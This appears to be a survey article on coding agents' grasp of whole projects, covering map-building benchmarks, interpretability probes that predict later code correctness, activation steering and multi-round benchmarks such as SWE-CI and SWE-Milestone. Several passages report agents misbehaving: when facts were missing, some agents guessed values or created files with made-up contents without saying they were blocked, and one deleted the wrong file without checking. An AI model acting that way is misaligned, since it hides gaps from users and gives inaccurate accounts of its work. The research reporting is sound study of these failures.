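The key also has 15 or 16 rules per project. Examples are that one module must not depend on another, that other code may use a module only through its public interface, and that data must pass through a chain of checks. The billing library's rule that every amount is in cents is a similar contract between modules.

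The agent gets 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching. Files have names like `mod_a.py`, so the agent can't infer what a module does from its name. After every three actions, it must write down its current beliefs about the modules, links and rules in a fixed format. The main score is the F1 of the links it lists.

To fully understand a project, an agent would have to build a picture of it, revise that picture when the project changes, and use it to make edits. The published experiments test only whether agents can build the picture. The framework has a revision phase, but the author wrote that experiments on it were still to come, and the agents never edit any code.

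GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.68 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.66. The best of four simple rule-based strategies scored 0.58, and the weaker models scored lower. The links Claude listed were almost all correct, but it listed only half of the total. GPT listed 60% and made more mistakes. The simple strategies found at most two of the four types of link, while the models together found all four. Claude found no data flows because it had read the code that runs the stages but hadn't opened the stages themselves.

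Exploring suited some models better than others. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.68 when it explored but only 0.46 when it received every file at once, while Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.47 when it explored and 0.70 with every file. The author suggests that 30 files at once overloaded GPT-5.3-Codex, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

Some models also lost what they had already worked out. Gemini 2.5 Pro built a reasonable map but dropped 12 correct links from one report to the next. Gemini 3 Flash listed only the last three to five modules it had looked at. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash never lost a correct link, so size alone doesn't explain the problem.

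These results all come from one run per model on each of three projects, so the small difference between GPT and Claude is not meaningful. However, GPT did better by exploring on all three projects.

*SWE-Shift* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents revise their beliefs. It makes 12 kinds of changes to the workspace during a task. A colleague may alter a distant dependency without touching the code the agent is editing, or new evidence may correct something the agent believed. The benchmark scores whether the agent then continues correctly. A failure would show that the agent didn't adapt, but not what it believed.

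### What an agent writes down and what it uses

An agent can know more about a project than it writes in its map. GPT-5.3-Codex listed 69% of the import links, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro listed 11–12% after opening a similar number of files. The Gemini models had seen the import lines and might have used them in an edit. The wording of the request also affects scores. Every model scored zero on the rules at first, but after the author added definitions and worked examples to the request, Claude scored 0.78 and GPT 0.74.

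The map can also overstate the knowledge an agent uses while coding, since the agent may ignore the map. Asking for the map changes the agent's behaviour too. GPT scored 14 points higher when it could reread its earlier maps than when it was asked for a map only at the end. An agent doing ordinary work gets no such reminders, so it may know less than its score suggests.

A better way to test what an agent uses is to remove a fact and see how its edits change. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *The Working Set of a Coding Agent*, built tasks with eight groups of files. Each group depended on one arbitrary value, and four hidden tests checked the work that needed it. When the researchers removed the values for two, four, six and then all eight groups, only the tests that depended on the missing values failed, and the number of passing tests fell from 32 to 24, 16, 8 and 0.

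When the facts were missing, the agents' behavior depended on the model. With all eight values missing, Claude Opus reported that it was blocked in all eight trials, Claude Haiku in one of eight, and GPT-5 in none. Agents that kept going guessed a value or created the missing file and made up its contents.

A record of which files an agent opened doesn't show what the model remembers from training. Mohammadi and colleagues asked models to update code for a new version of Pydantic, a popular Python library, without access to any files. In 32 of 36 trials, the result passed the same 53 of 79 tests. When the researchers renamed everything in the library, 66 of 70 trials passed the same 24 tests. The models had been relying on the library's familiar names, which wouldn't help with a company's private code.

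### Keeping track of one's own edits

An agent also has to remember the changes it has made to a project. *RefactorBench* (Gautam, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 100 refactoring tasks, which change how code is organised without changing what it does. A typical task is renaming a function and updating every file that uses it. The reference solutions edited four files on average.

SWE-agent with GPT-4 completed 22% of the tasks (the paper gives 18% in one place), while a programmer given five minutes per task completed 87%. Even when the instructions named every file to edit, the agent completed 27%. It never completed a task that involved more than six files.

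One reason was that the scaffold showed the model only its last five observations, while an average run took nearly 60 actions. Gautam and colleagues gave the agent a summary of all its edits so far before each step. The summary contained no new information about the project, but the agent completed 43.9% more tasks and 71% more subtasks than the original.

The scaffold also made it harder for agents to plan within a task. It rejected edits that left errors in a file, but refactoring often has to break code temporarily, such as when a function has been renamed but its callers still use the old name. Agents then spent much of their context on error messages and sometimes stopped after fixing the error, without returning to the original task.

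These scores are now mainly of historical interest. An updated SWE-agent with GPT-4o scored about the same. But Gautam and colleagues reported early signs that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, solved many more of the tasks.

Current agents can keep far more of a run in context, but that context can include old file contents that are no longer accurate. *StateTape* (2026) points out that an agent's own edits make its earlier readings false, and that other methods for managing context don't track this. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) demonstrates the same problem when someone else makes the change. An agent reads that a shop ships orders of 100 or more for free, and then somebody lowers the minimum to 50. When asked about an order of 60, the agent relies on its earlier reading and wrongly answers that the customer must pay for shipping.

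### Reaching the right code and still failing

In *Coherence Collapse*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 16,758 runs with the developers' own fixes to test whether agents fail mainly because they can't find the right code. If so, better search and better maps would solve most of the problem. According to DAPLab's summary, also titled *Coherence Collapse* (2026) and hosted by Columbia University, the aim was to distinguish failures to find the code from failures to maintain a coherent solution.

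For each failed run, Kim and colleagues checked whether the agent had opened at least half of the files changed in the developers' fix, read at least half of the changed functions, and edited at least half of them. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues from Python projects, five stronger models passed all three checks in 60–69% of their failures with two of the agent systems. In those runs, the agent had edited functions that needed changing, but the resulting code was wrong.

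This overstates how well the agents understood the projects. The average fix changed 2.1 functions, so an agent that edited one of two and overlooked the other would pass all three checks. The result also depends on the benchmark. On PolyBench Verified, which covers four languages, only 31% of GPT-5's failures with SWE-agent were of this kind. In another 41%, it opened the right files but missed most of the functions it needed to read.

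Kim and colleagues then classified 914 of the SWE-bench failures in which the agent had reached the right code. In 40% of them, the agent made progress and then lost it, a pattern they call coherence collapse. Most of these agents edited the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remained in the final version. Others wrote something close to the developers' fix and later overwrote it. In five runs, the agent produced exactly the developers' fix and then undid it.

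All five fixes passed the tests when the researchers resubmitted them, but the researchers knew which version to keep, and an agent doesn't. An agent could save any version that passes the project's existing tests, but those tests may pass without the fix too. The categories also describe what happened to the code, not why it happened. An agent that discards three edits may be confused or may be trying out ideas.

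### Whether longer context windows help

A large context window can help when the whole project fits inside it. Sehgal and colleagues had Claude Haiku diagnose eight real bugs in two small Python projects. With keyword search, it found the file responsible in 6 of 24 trials. With the whole repository in its context window, it found the file in 14 of 16. In a third setup, it searched with notes from another model that had already investigated the same bug, and found the file in 21 of 24. That matched the full repository's success rate and used about a quarter of the tokens. But the notes could contain the answer, so the comparison between keyword search alone and the full repository is better evidence of the value of a large window.

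Models can also use facts from much earlier in the context. In experiments by Mohammadi and colleagues, models used a fact just as well when it was 128,000 characters (about 30,000 tokens) away from the edit as when it was right beside it. In another, longer test, agents kept following 16 rules through up to 96 later tasks and roughly 140,000 tokens without rereading the rules.

GPT-5.3-Codex described projects worse when it could see every file. It is unclear whether longer runs cause coherence collapse. Coherence collapse accounted for 22% of the classified failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 64% in the longest. But repeated editing itself makes a run longer, and agents overwrote nearly correct fixes just as often in short runs as in long ones.

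### Finding the code, knowing the rules and acting on them

A resolve rate combines an agent's ability to find the relevant code, know the rules that apply to it, and act on them. Some agents fail at the first step. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to delete an irrelevant file but removed the wrong one without checking which files the rest of the project imported.

Other agents find the code but don't know the project's rules. *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) mentions an untested rule about which layers of the code may depend on which others. *ContextCov* (2026) gives an example from the code editor VS Code, where an agent asked to add a function for tidying file paths might put it beside the code that calls it. That placement works for the task but can break the project's rules about which layer such code belongs in.

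Agents don't reliably learn a project's conventions from its code. Mohammadi and colleagues had agents add to projects whose code followed good conventions, such as keeping money in whole cents. With only the code to learn from, agents followed the conventions in 33% of their decisions. When a written standard stated them, agents followed them every time. The agents could follow the conventions, but either didn't infer them from the code or didn't treat them as binding.

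The agents followed bad standards just as faithfully. When the standard required a worse practice, such as dividing money into floating-point numbers, they never chose the better one, even though the surrounding code used it. Real standards often conflict with the code. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) found that the code already broke almost one in five rules in agents' instruction files on the day the rules were written. When they conflict, the agent has to work out whether the rule or the code reflects what the developers want.

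## What a model's internal states show about code it has not yet written

The tests of project-level awareness described so far rely on what agents write, read and edit. Researchers with access to a model's weights can also record the numbers it computes while it works and search them for information about the program. In July 2026, a study of two such models found that these numbers could be used to predict, better than chance, whether the code would pass its tests up to about 25 steps later. The researchers called this range the latent programming horizon. The agent may be planning that far ahead, but much simpler processes would produce similar results.

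### Hidden states, probes and AUC

For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers, typically a few thousand. Each layer in turn adds its results to these numbers, and the running total is called the residual stream. The list at one token and one layer is a hidden state. According to *Undercurrent* (2026), the residual stream has become the standard place to look for information inside a model.

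A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from a hidden state. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the hidden state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers fit w and b on examples where they know the answer, then test the probe on new ones. The language model doesn't change. The probe has to be simple because a more powerful classifier might learn to compute the answer itself, and its success would then show little about the model.

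Probes are usually evaluated by their AUC (area under the curve), the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Suppose a probe for correct code gives three correct programs scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two incorrect ones 0.5 and 0.2. The correct program has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a correct and an incorrect program, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

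AUC is more informative than accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. If 95% of programs parse, a probe that always predicts "parses" is 95% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5.

### What the probes read about the current code

The July study ran two open-weight models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in the mini-swe-agent scaffold with a limit of 100 steps. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark that covers several programming languages. The researchers collected 22,714 runs on 1,231 tasks, about 18 per task across the two models.

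They gave the code four yes-or-no labels:

- It parses, meaning that it has no syntax errors.
- It is fully correct, meaning that it passes the task's test suite.
- It is partly correct, meaning that the agent has reduced the number of failing tests.
- It causes a regression.

They then trained a separate probe for each label, model, benchmark and layer. These are the AUCs at the best layer for the code as it currently stands:

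| Label | Laguna, Verified | Qwen, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Fully correct | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| Partly correct | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| Causes a regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

When the researchers shuffled the labels and retrained the probes, the AUC fell to 0.50, so the probes had found a real relationship between the hidden states and the code. Whether code would parse was hard to predict on SWE-bench Verified, probably because nearly all the code there parses, so the probe has few failures to learn from.

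The signal was strongest in the middle layers. For full correctness with Qwen on SWE-bench Verified, the AUC was 0.65 at layer 1, 0.83 at layer 31 and 0.75 at layer 40, the last. The researchers suggest that the final layers lose some general information about the program to choose the next token.

When probes for full correctness were trained on one benchmark and tested on the other, Qwen's still scored 0.77 and 0.78 and Laguna's scored 0.65 and 0.67, drops of 0.04 to 0.09. The regression probes lost up to 0.11, and the parsing probes fell close to chance. A probe that had memorised particular tasks or projects would not transfer as well as the correctness probes did, so those probes must be using something that the two benchmarks share.

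That shared information may be test results rather than a deep understanding of the program. An agent often runs tests and reads the results, so correct code should be easy to recognise from a hidden state recorded just after the words "all tests passed". The benchmark's tests may differ from the agent's, but their results will often agree.

### Predicting later steps

The researchers then kept the same hidden states but changed the labels to show whether the code was correct k steps later. With k = 10, for example, a probe receives the state from step 20 and learns to predict whether the code will be correct at step 30. In the billing example, the agent might still be searching for the callers of `price` at step 20 and not yet have edited the invoice or the checkout. The researchers trained probes for values of k from 0 to 50.

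For Laguna, the approximate AUCs for full correctness at the best layer were:

| Steps ahead | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The AUC dropped most steeply just after k = 0, kept falling until about 25 steps, and then levelled off. Qwen's curves had the same shape. On SWE-bench Pro, the probes were still clearly better than chance at 50 steps, but on SWE-bench Verified their predictions were already weak at 25.

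The scores at k = 0 differ a little from those in the first table because the lookahead test used fewer runs. To predict 50 steps ahead, the researchers needed runs with at least 50 steps left, which kept only 40–60% of the total. They repeated the analysis predicting at most 15 steps ahead, which kept 90–99% of the runs, and found the same decline. The results beyond 15 steps still depend on the longer runs, which may be unusual.

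The transfer results show that probes for the current code also work on another benchmark, but they don't show that probes for later code do.

### How a state can predict later code without a plan

The label changes only when the agent edits the code, and the median run in the July study had just two edits. In most steps, an agent reads files or runs commands. In *PAUSE* (2026), the first edit to the source code came at a median of 60% of the way through a run. The code 25 steps from now may therefore be identical to the current code, in which case a probe can predict its label from information about the current code.

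Suppose researchers pick 100 moments from different runs, 50 when the code is correct and 50 when it is incorrect. Over the next 25 steps, the correct or incorrect label stays the same for 40 moments in each group and flips for the other 10. Suppose also that the hidden state contains no information about the future and indicates whether the current code is correct with only 80% accuracy.

A probe for the current label then has an AUC of 0.80. The same reading also predicts the label 25 steps later. It is right if it reads the present correctly and the label stays the same, or if it misreads the present and the label flips:

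0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Because the two groups are the same size and the reading is a simple yes or no, 0.68 is also the AUC. The example's AUC has therefore fallen from 0.80 to 0.68 without any foresight. Laguna's actual scores on SWE-bench Pro fell from 0.82 to 0.65. The share of labels that flip in the example is invented, so the close match proves nothing about the real agents, but the example does show that persistent labels would produce a slow decline.

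Task difficulty could explain why the curves level off. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard, and the code is correct at 60% of moments in the easy tasks but only 40% in the hard ones. A hidden state that encodes only whether the task is easy gives an AUC of 0.60. The AUC is the same for the current label and the labels 25 and 50 steps later, because the task's difficulty doesn't change during the run. The curve for SWE-bench Pro levels off at about 0.60. Information about a specific plan should become less useful as the horizon grows, so a flat curve seems more likely to reflect task difficulty.

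An early mistake could have a similar effect. If an agent misunderstands a bug at step 7, its later hidden states may reflect that misunderstanding, and a probe could use them to predict failure at step 40, even though the agent itself would not have predicted it.

The study's controls don't rule out these explanations. Shuffling the labels breaks the hidden states' link to the current code as well as to later code, so it can't show which link the probes rely on. Transfer between benchmarks makes it unlikely that the probes memorised individual tasks, but signs of a hard task, such as repeated error messages, could look much the same in both benchmarks. The study compares the lookahead curves with a chance level of 0.50, but a predictor given the current label and the task's difficulty would be a more useful baseline.

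The researchers acknowledge that their probes show only which information is present, and that testing whether the agent uses it would require changing the hidden states and measuring the effect on its edits. They also note that their labels were unbalanced and that they studied only two models in one scaffold.

Researchers could do some stronger tests with the existing runs. They could look only at moments when the code is failing and test whether the hidden state predicts which runs will fix it. They could also compare runs of the same task, since there are about 18 per task. If a probe could predict which of several failing attempts at one task would succeed, neither the current label nor the task's difficulty would explain the result. An early mistake still could, so even this result would not show that the model has a plan.

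The distinction matters for the claim that an agent chooses its current step with a later one in mind. But a developer who only wants to stop hopeless runs early could use any reliable prediction, whatever its source.

### Earlier evidence of look-ahead inside networks

Researchers faced the same problem of interpretation before anyone probed coding agents. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) proposed two reasons why a model's hidden states might help it with later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something it doesn't need yet because it will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and the results happen to be useful later too.

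Wu and colleagues tested whether models pre-cache, which means computing information at one token for use at later ones. Training normally adjusts the computation at each token to improve the predictions at later tokens too. They removed that influence to produce "myopic" models, which are not trained to prepare for later tokens. If an ordinary model does much better than a myopic one, it must be pre-caching.

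The first experiment used a task that rewards preparation. The model receives a series of numbers and sometimes has to output the sum of a sine function applied to each of the previous ten. The efficient method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it, even though the current answer doesn't need it. Ordinary models learned to do this and had errors below 0.1. The myopic models had errors of about 1.0 to 1.3, while always answering zero gave an error of 1.26.

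On ordinary text the difference was small. For the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, the prediction error was 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that could not use earlier tokens had an error of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier hidden states came from breadcrumbs. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested, which had 2.8 billion parameters. Today's coding models are much larger and may well prepare more, but the experiment did not test them.

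How far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to produce strings from a formal grammar held information mostly about the next few tokens, while models trained on a long path-finding task held a good deal of information about distant tokens.

The best evidence of look-ahead comes from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. They switched off the search, so the network had to choose a move in a single pass. They tested whether the network also represented the move it would play after the opponent's reply.

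A probe predicted that later move with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on an untrained copy of the network, so the probe was not computing the move by itself.

Jenner and colleagues then used activation patching, which copies hidden states from one run of a network into another. They took a puzzle and a slightly altered version in which a different move was best. The network keeps a separate hidden state for each square of the board, which let them copy the state of one square from the altered puzzle into the original and check whether the network still found the right move.

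Changing the square where the later move would land reduced the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13% on average. Changing even the most influential unrelated square had a much smaller effect. The network was therefore using information about a future move to choose its present one. The July study lacks this kind of evidence.

The result covers only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, which Jenner and colleagues chose because they were the most likely to need look-ahead. They showed that the network follows one line of play but didn't test whether it compares several. The look-ahead also may not determine which move the network plays. A follow-up, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), studied puzzles whose solution the network appears to find and then "forget", and reports that learned preferences can override the look-ahead.

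The best-known evidence that language models plan ahead comes from rhymes. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line that ended in "grab it", and the model completed the couplet with a line that ended in "rabbit". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes how the Anthropic team found a representation of "rabbit" that was active before the model wrote the second line. When the team changed that representation, the model ended the line with a different word and also changed the words leading up to it.

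Hanna and Ameisen used this case to define latent planning. In their definition, an internal representation of a future word must cause the model both to write that word and to write something beforehand that makes the word fit. They argue that a probe's ability to predict the word is not enough. If a model always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many future numbers, but the model wouldn't need a plan.

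One test used sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model needs "an" before "accountant". In Qwen-3 models with 4 billion parameters or more, suppressing the representation of "accountant" made "an" less likely. Only the models with at least 14 billion parameters chose the right article consistently. On rhyming couplets, the Qwen-3 models often identified a rhyme in advance but rarely shaped the line to fit it.

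*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) gives a clear case of a probe finding information that the model doesn't use. In the largest models of three families, probes could predict a couplet's coming rhyme from hidden states at the line break between its two lines. Ma and Rui then replaced those states with ones from a couplet that had a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, the new rhyme appeared in up to 63% of attempts. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the replacement had almost no effect, because those models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line when generating the rhyming word.

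The coding agents' hidden states might resemble those of Gemma or those of Qwen and Llama, and probing alone can't determine which. In Ma and Rui's test on ordinary text, probes could predict a few tokens ahead, but at eight tokens they did no better than predictions based on word frequencies. A single step of a coding agent can contain hundreds of tokens, so the 25 steps can span thousands. However, the probes in the July study predicted only one yes-or-no fact about the later code, which is far less than knowing what the agent would write.

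### Changing the hidden states of agents

The most direct next experiment would be to change a coding agent's hidden states and see whether its later edits change. One common method is activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to the hidden states while the model runs. Several studies in 2026 steered agents, but none tested whether the agents use information about code they have not yet written.

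In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) steered Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B, a predecessor of the Qwen model in the July study, towards autonomy. This reduced its requests for help from about 1.0 to 0.1 per scenario and raised its other tool calls from 0.3 to 2.1. Yap also trained one probe for eagerness to use tools and another for willingness to take risks. The two were almost equally accurate, but only steering with the first produced the intended behaviour. Steering with the second mostly made the agent do less. An accurate probe can therefore detect something that has little to do with how the model makes its choices.

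Yap's steering for autonomy worked when applied while the model was reading its prompt, but had no effect when applied only while the model was writing. Yap concludes that the model commits to asking or acting before it starts to write. Similarly, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could often predict, before a reasoning model had written any of its reasoning, whether it would call a tool. Their steering results suggested that this early decision affects what follows. These findings concern the next action, so they show only a very short look-ahead.

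Steering can also fail when the format changes. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026), researchers used the weights of a trained probe to steer a web agent that sometimes tried to use page elements that didn't exist. This cut these errors by up to 85% but turned 7% of valid actions into errors. Both the probe and the steering became much less effective when the researchers presented the list of actions as numbered text instead of JSON, which shows that the direction they had found was partly tied to the format.

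The closest work on coding agents is *TACT*, a 2026 method that steers them away from "overthinking" (continuing to reason about information they already have) and "overacting" (continuing to issue commands without using the results). *Optimistic Online Learning for Coding Agents with Aggregate Feedback* (Luan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends TACT with a system that chooses among eight steering settings at every turn. Before each choice, the system estimates how close each setting would bring the agent's hidden states to a normal range. It corrects those estimates after learning whether the whole task succeeded.

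They tested this with Qwen3.5-27B in mini-swe-agent, on SWE-bench Verified and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks:

| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.0% | 28.1% |
| Best fixed steering | 62.0% | 32.6% |
| Adaptive steering | 65.0% | 34.8% |

On SWE-bench Verified, adaptive steering solved about 50 more of the 500 tasks than no steering. The difference on Terminal-Bench 2.0 was about six of 89 tasks, so it is less certain. Changing hidden states can therefore make a coding agent more successful, but Luan and colleagues didn't measure foresight. An agent that stops repeating itself may solve more tasks without looking any further ahead.

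Steering along the July study's correctness direction would have the same weakness. Even if the agent then wrote better code, the direction might represent confidence, persistence or care rather than correctness. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) warns that steering can succeed along a direction that doesn't match anything the model normally uses.

A more convincing experiment would follow Hanna and Ameisen's two conditions. Suppose the agent later makes `price` return an amount with its currency in some runs and a bare number in others. Researchers could copy hidden states from one kind of run into the other before the agent edits anything. If the agent were planning, the copied states should change both the return type it eventually writes and the steps that prepare for it, such as which callers it opens and whether it looks for an existing currency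 class. A change in the return type alone would show that the states influence the edit, but not that the agent works towards it.

### Later steps and later requests

All of this evidence concerns the planning horizon within one task. Every run in the July study starts with one issue and ends when the agent submits its fix or reaches the step limit. The labels come from the tests for that issue, so even a perfect probe would show only how much information the hidden states contain about the current task's outcome.

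In the billing library, such a probe would give the same result whether `price` returned a bare number or an amount with its currency, because both versions pass the tests.

Researchers would need labels from later tasks to look for the longer horizon. They could record an agent's hidden states during one change, have agents make further changes to the resulting code, and train a probe on the recorded states to predict how many places the later changes affect or how many tests they break. The probe might still only be detecting tidy code, which tends to be easier to extend whatever comes next. To rule that out, researchers could use pairs of projects that differ only in their announced plans, as in the behavioural test described earlier.

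## Tests in which each change builds on the last

Researchers who judge an agent by its behaviour also need later tasks. On SWE-bench and most other coding benchmarks, every task starts from code that human developers wrote, and the benchmark discards the agent's edit after scoring it. If an agent makes `price` return a bare number and the next task is to add yen, the agent doesn't have to deal with its earlier choice, because the new task starts from the human developers' version.

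In several benchmarks published in 2026, including *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), each request builds on the code the agent wrote for earlier ones. Agents do much worse on these benchmarks than on isolated tasks. The cause is harder to identify, because a late failure can result from poor preparation for later requests or from an ordinary mistake the agent never found.

### Choices in designing a chained benchmark

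An agent faces the consequences of its earlier choices only if the benchmark carries the agent's code forward from one task to the next. Even then, a low score on the next task doesn't show whether the earlier code was wrong or was correct but hard to extend. Many benchmarks also carry the conversation forward, so earlier requests and test results stay in the agent's context window, where they can help or distract it.

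Designers also decide how much of the interface to prescribe. Hidden tests call functions by name, so an agent that picks a different name fails even if its code works. *Beyond Isolated Tasks* (Shastry, Senrayan and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the agent the names and inputs of the functions that the tests call. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also specifies constants and error messages. Prescribing these details makes the scoring fairer but removes some of the decisions in which foresight would matter most. If the request for euros said exactly what `price` must return, an agent that expected foreign sales would have to return the same thing as one that didn't, though they could still organise the code behind it differently.

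Feedback matters as well, because an agent that hears nothing about failed tests has to find its mistakes itself. And a longer chain gives a poor choice more time to cause trouble, but it also gives the agent more chances to slip up. Four benchmarks from 2026 settle these matters differently:

| Benchmark | Length of a chain | What the agent learns about failed tests |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-CI | Up to 20 rounds | A document describing the most urgent gaps, before each round |
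| SWE-Milestone | 9–23 milestones | The hidden tests run on a separate copy while the agent carries on |
| SWE-STEP | 3–11 pull requests | Error logs, within a limit of three attempts per pull request |
| FeatureArc | 2–10 stages | Nothing |

Schmid's *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes EvoCode-Bench, whose 26 tasks are chains of similar length, with 5 to 15 rounds each.

### Scoring a project over many rounds

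Each of the 100 tasks in SWE-CI (March 2026) consists of two versions of a Python project, a base commit and a target commit. The versions are, on average, 233 days and 71 commits apart. Chen and colleagues began with 4,923 projects that had at least three years of active maintenance and a set of unit tests. They looked for stretches of history in which the project's outside dependencies stayed the same, so that one software environment could run both versions. The final tasks come from 68 projects.

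Two agents, an "architect" and a "programmer", then try to turn the base version into one that passes the target's tests:

1. The architect reads the tests that the target passes and the current code doesn't. It traces the failures to the source code and writes a document with at most five requirements, which describe the expected behaviour and leave the implementation open.
2. The programmer reads the document and edits the code.
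3. The benchmark runs the tests, and the next round starts from the edited code.

This continues for up to 20 rounds. The same model normally plays both roles, so a low score may come from poor requirements as well as poor code.

After each round, SWE-CI computes a "normalized change". Let n(c) be the number of the target's tests that the code c passes, c₀ the base version and c\* the target. If the code passes at least as many tests as the base version, then

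a(c) = (n(c) − n(c₀)) / (n(c\*) − n(c₀))

If the code passes fewer tests than the base, the denominator is instead n(c₀), the number of tests the base passes. Suppose the base passes 100 tests and the target passes 150. Code that passes 130 scores 30/50, or 0.6, and code that passes 90 scores −10/100, or −0.1. The formula uses only the total number of passing tests, so an agent that fixes 40 tests and breaks 10 gets the same 0.6 as one that fixes 30 and breaks none.

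EvoScore combines the rounds into a weighted average:

e = Σ γⁱ a(cᵢ) / Σ γⁱ

Here i runs from the first round to the last, and γ is a number the researchers choose. Every round counts equally when γ = 1, and later rounds count more when γ is larger. If one agent scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 over three rounds and another scores 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, both average 0.5. With γ = 2 the weights are 2, 4 and 8, so the first agent's EvoScore is 6.4/14, or 0.46, and the second's is 8.2/14, or 0.59.

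Chen and colleagues reason that easily maintained code should pass more and more tests as the work goes on. But the score could also rise for other reasons, such as the architect happening to leave the easiest requirements until last.

Chen and colleagues tested 20 models from eight companies. Within each company, newer models always scored higher, and models released in 2026 improved by more than their predecessors had. Claude Opus models did best. When they increased γ, models from Kimi, GLM and Qwen moved up the ranking, and those from MiniMax, DeepSeek and OpenAI moved down. The researchers suspect that differences in training caused these shifts, but they didn't test this.

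Regressions were common. The zero-regression rate is the share of tasks in which the agents never broke a test that had been passing. It was below 0.25 for most models, and only two Claude Opus models exceeded 0.5. It is less clear whether regressions become more frequent in later rounds, because they did for 12 of the 20 models, close to an even split.

These rates look worse than they would in ordinary use because SWE-CI doesn't let the architect or the programmer run tests. The agent in the billing example found both callers of `price` through failed tests. Under SWE-CI's rules, it would have had to find them by reading the code, and missing one would have counted as a regression. The zero-regression rate therefore measures change impact analysis more than it predicts how often an agent in ordinary use will leave something broken.

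SWE-CI is also a weak test of how well an agent prepares for unknown requests, because its target is fixed in advance. The architect sees every remaining failure from the first round, and the programmer may consult the test files, so a careful reader could know all the requirements at the start. The 71 commits in between don't appear as separate requests. The instructions also forbid the programmer to expand the scope or "over-develop".

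### The fall from isolated tasks to sequences

SWE-Milestone, first published in March 2026 under the name EvoClaw, reveals its requests one after another. Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Milestone*, thought single commits too small to serve as requests, since many only fix a typo, and whole releases too large, since they bundle hundreds of changes. They grouped commits into milestones, each with one coherent purpose, using a pipeline called DeepCommit:

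1. It analyses the project's history to find commits that rewrite lines from earlier commits, and files that tend to change together.
2. A language model picks "seed" commits that begin a new line of development and gathers the related commits around each seed.
3. The model works out which milestones depend on which. It splits milestones that are too large and merges those that are too small.
4. Agents rebuild the project at each milestone by applying the commits in their new order, then check that the code compiles and the tests run. If a commit doesn't fit, they add a missing dependency or move the commit to another milestone.

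The result is 98 milestones from seven projects in five programming languages. A milestone becomes available once the agent has finished the ones it depends on. The milestones are large changes, and the developers' own versions modified an average of 27 files each.

The benchmark scores each milestone by its tests. It uses the words "recall" and "precision" for something different from the overlap between predicted and actual impact sets:

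Recall = fixed / required

Precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

"Required" is the number of fail-to-pass tests, "fixed" is how many of them the agent got to pass, and "broken" is the number of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The milestone's score combines recall and precision with the F1 formula.

An average milestone has 17 fail-to-pass tests and 6,218 pass-to-pass tests, so the score is very sensitive to regressions. If an agent makes all 17 new tests pass but breaks 54 old ones (fewer than 1% of them), its recall is 1, its precision is 18/72, or 0.25, and its score is only 0.4. An unrepaired break can also lower the scores of later milestones.

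Leading models scored above 80% when each milestone started from the developers' code. The best score when models built on their own code was 38.03%, by Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenHands scaffold. The largest drop was on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93.2% to 21.1%. The highest resolve rate when the milestones were done in sequence was 13.37%, by Gemini 3 Pro. All these models date from late 2025 or early 2026.

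Deng and colleagues found that cumulative recall grew in a nearly straight line while precision levelled off. Agents kept implementing new behaviour at a steady rate, and the researchers conclude that they struggle mainly to preserve what already works. In *EvoClaw*, a blog post on the benchmark, Deng and Chen extrapolate the curve for Claude Opus 4.6 to a ceiling of about 45%. But agents also implemented less of the new behaviour than they could have. A score above 80% requires a recall of at least two thirds, and the best recall in sequence was 56%.

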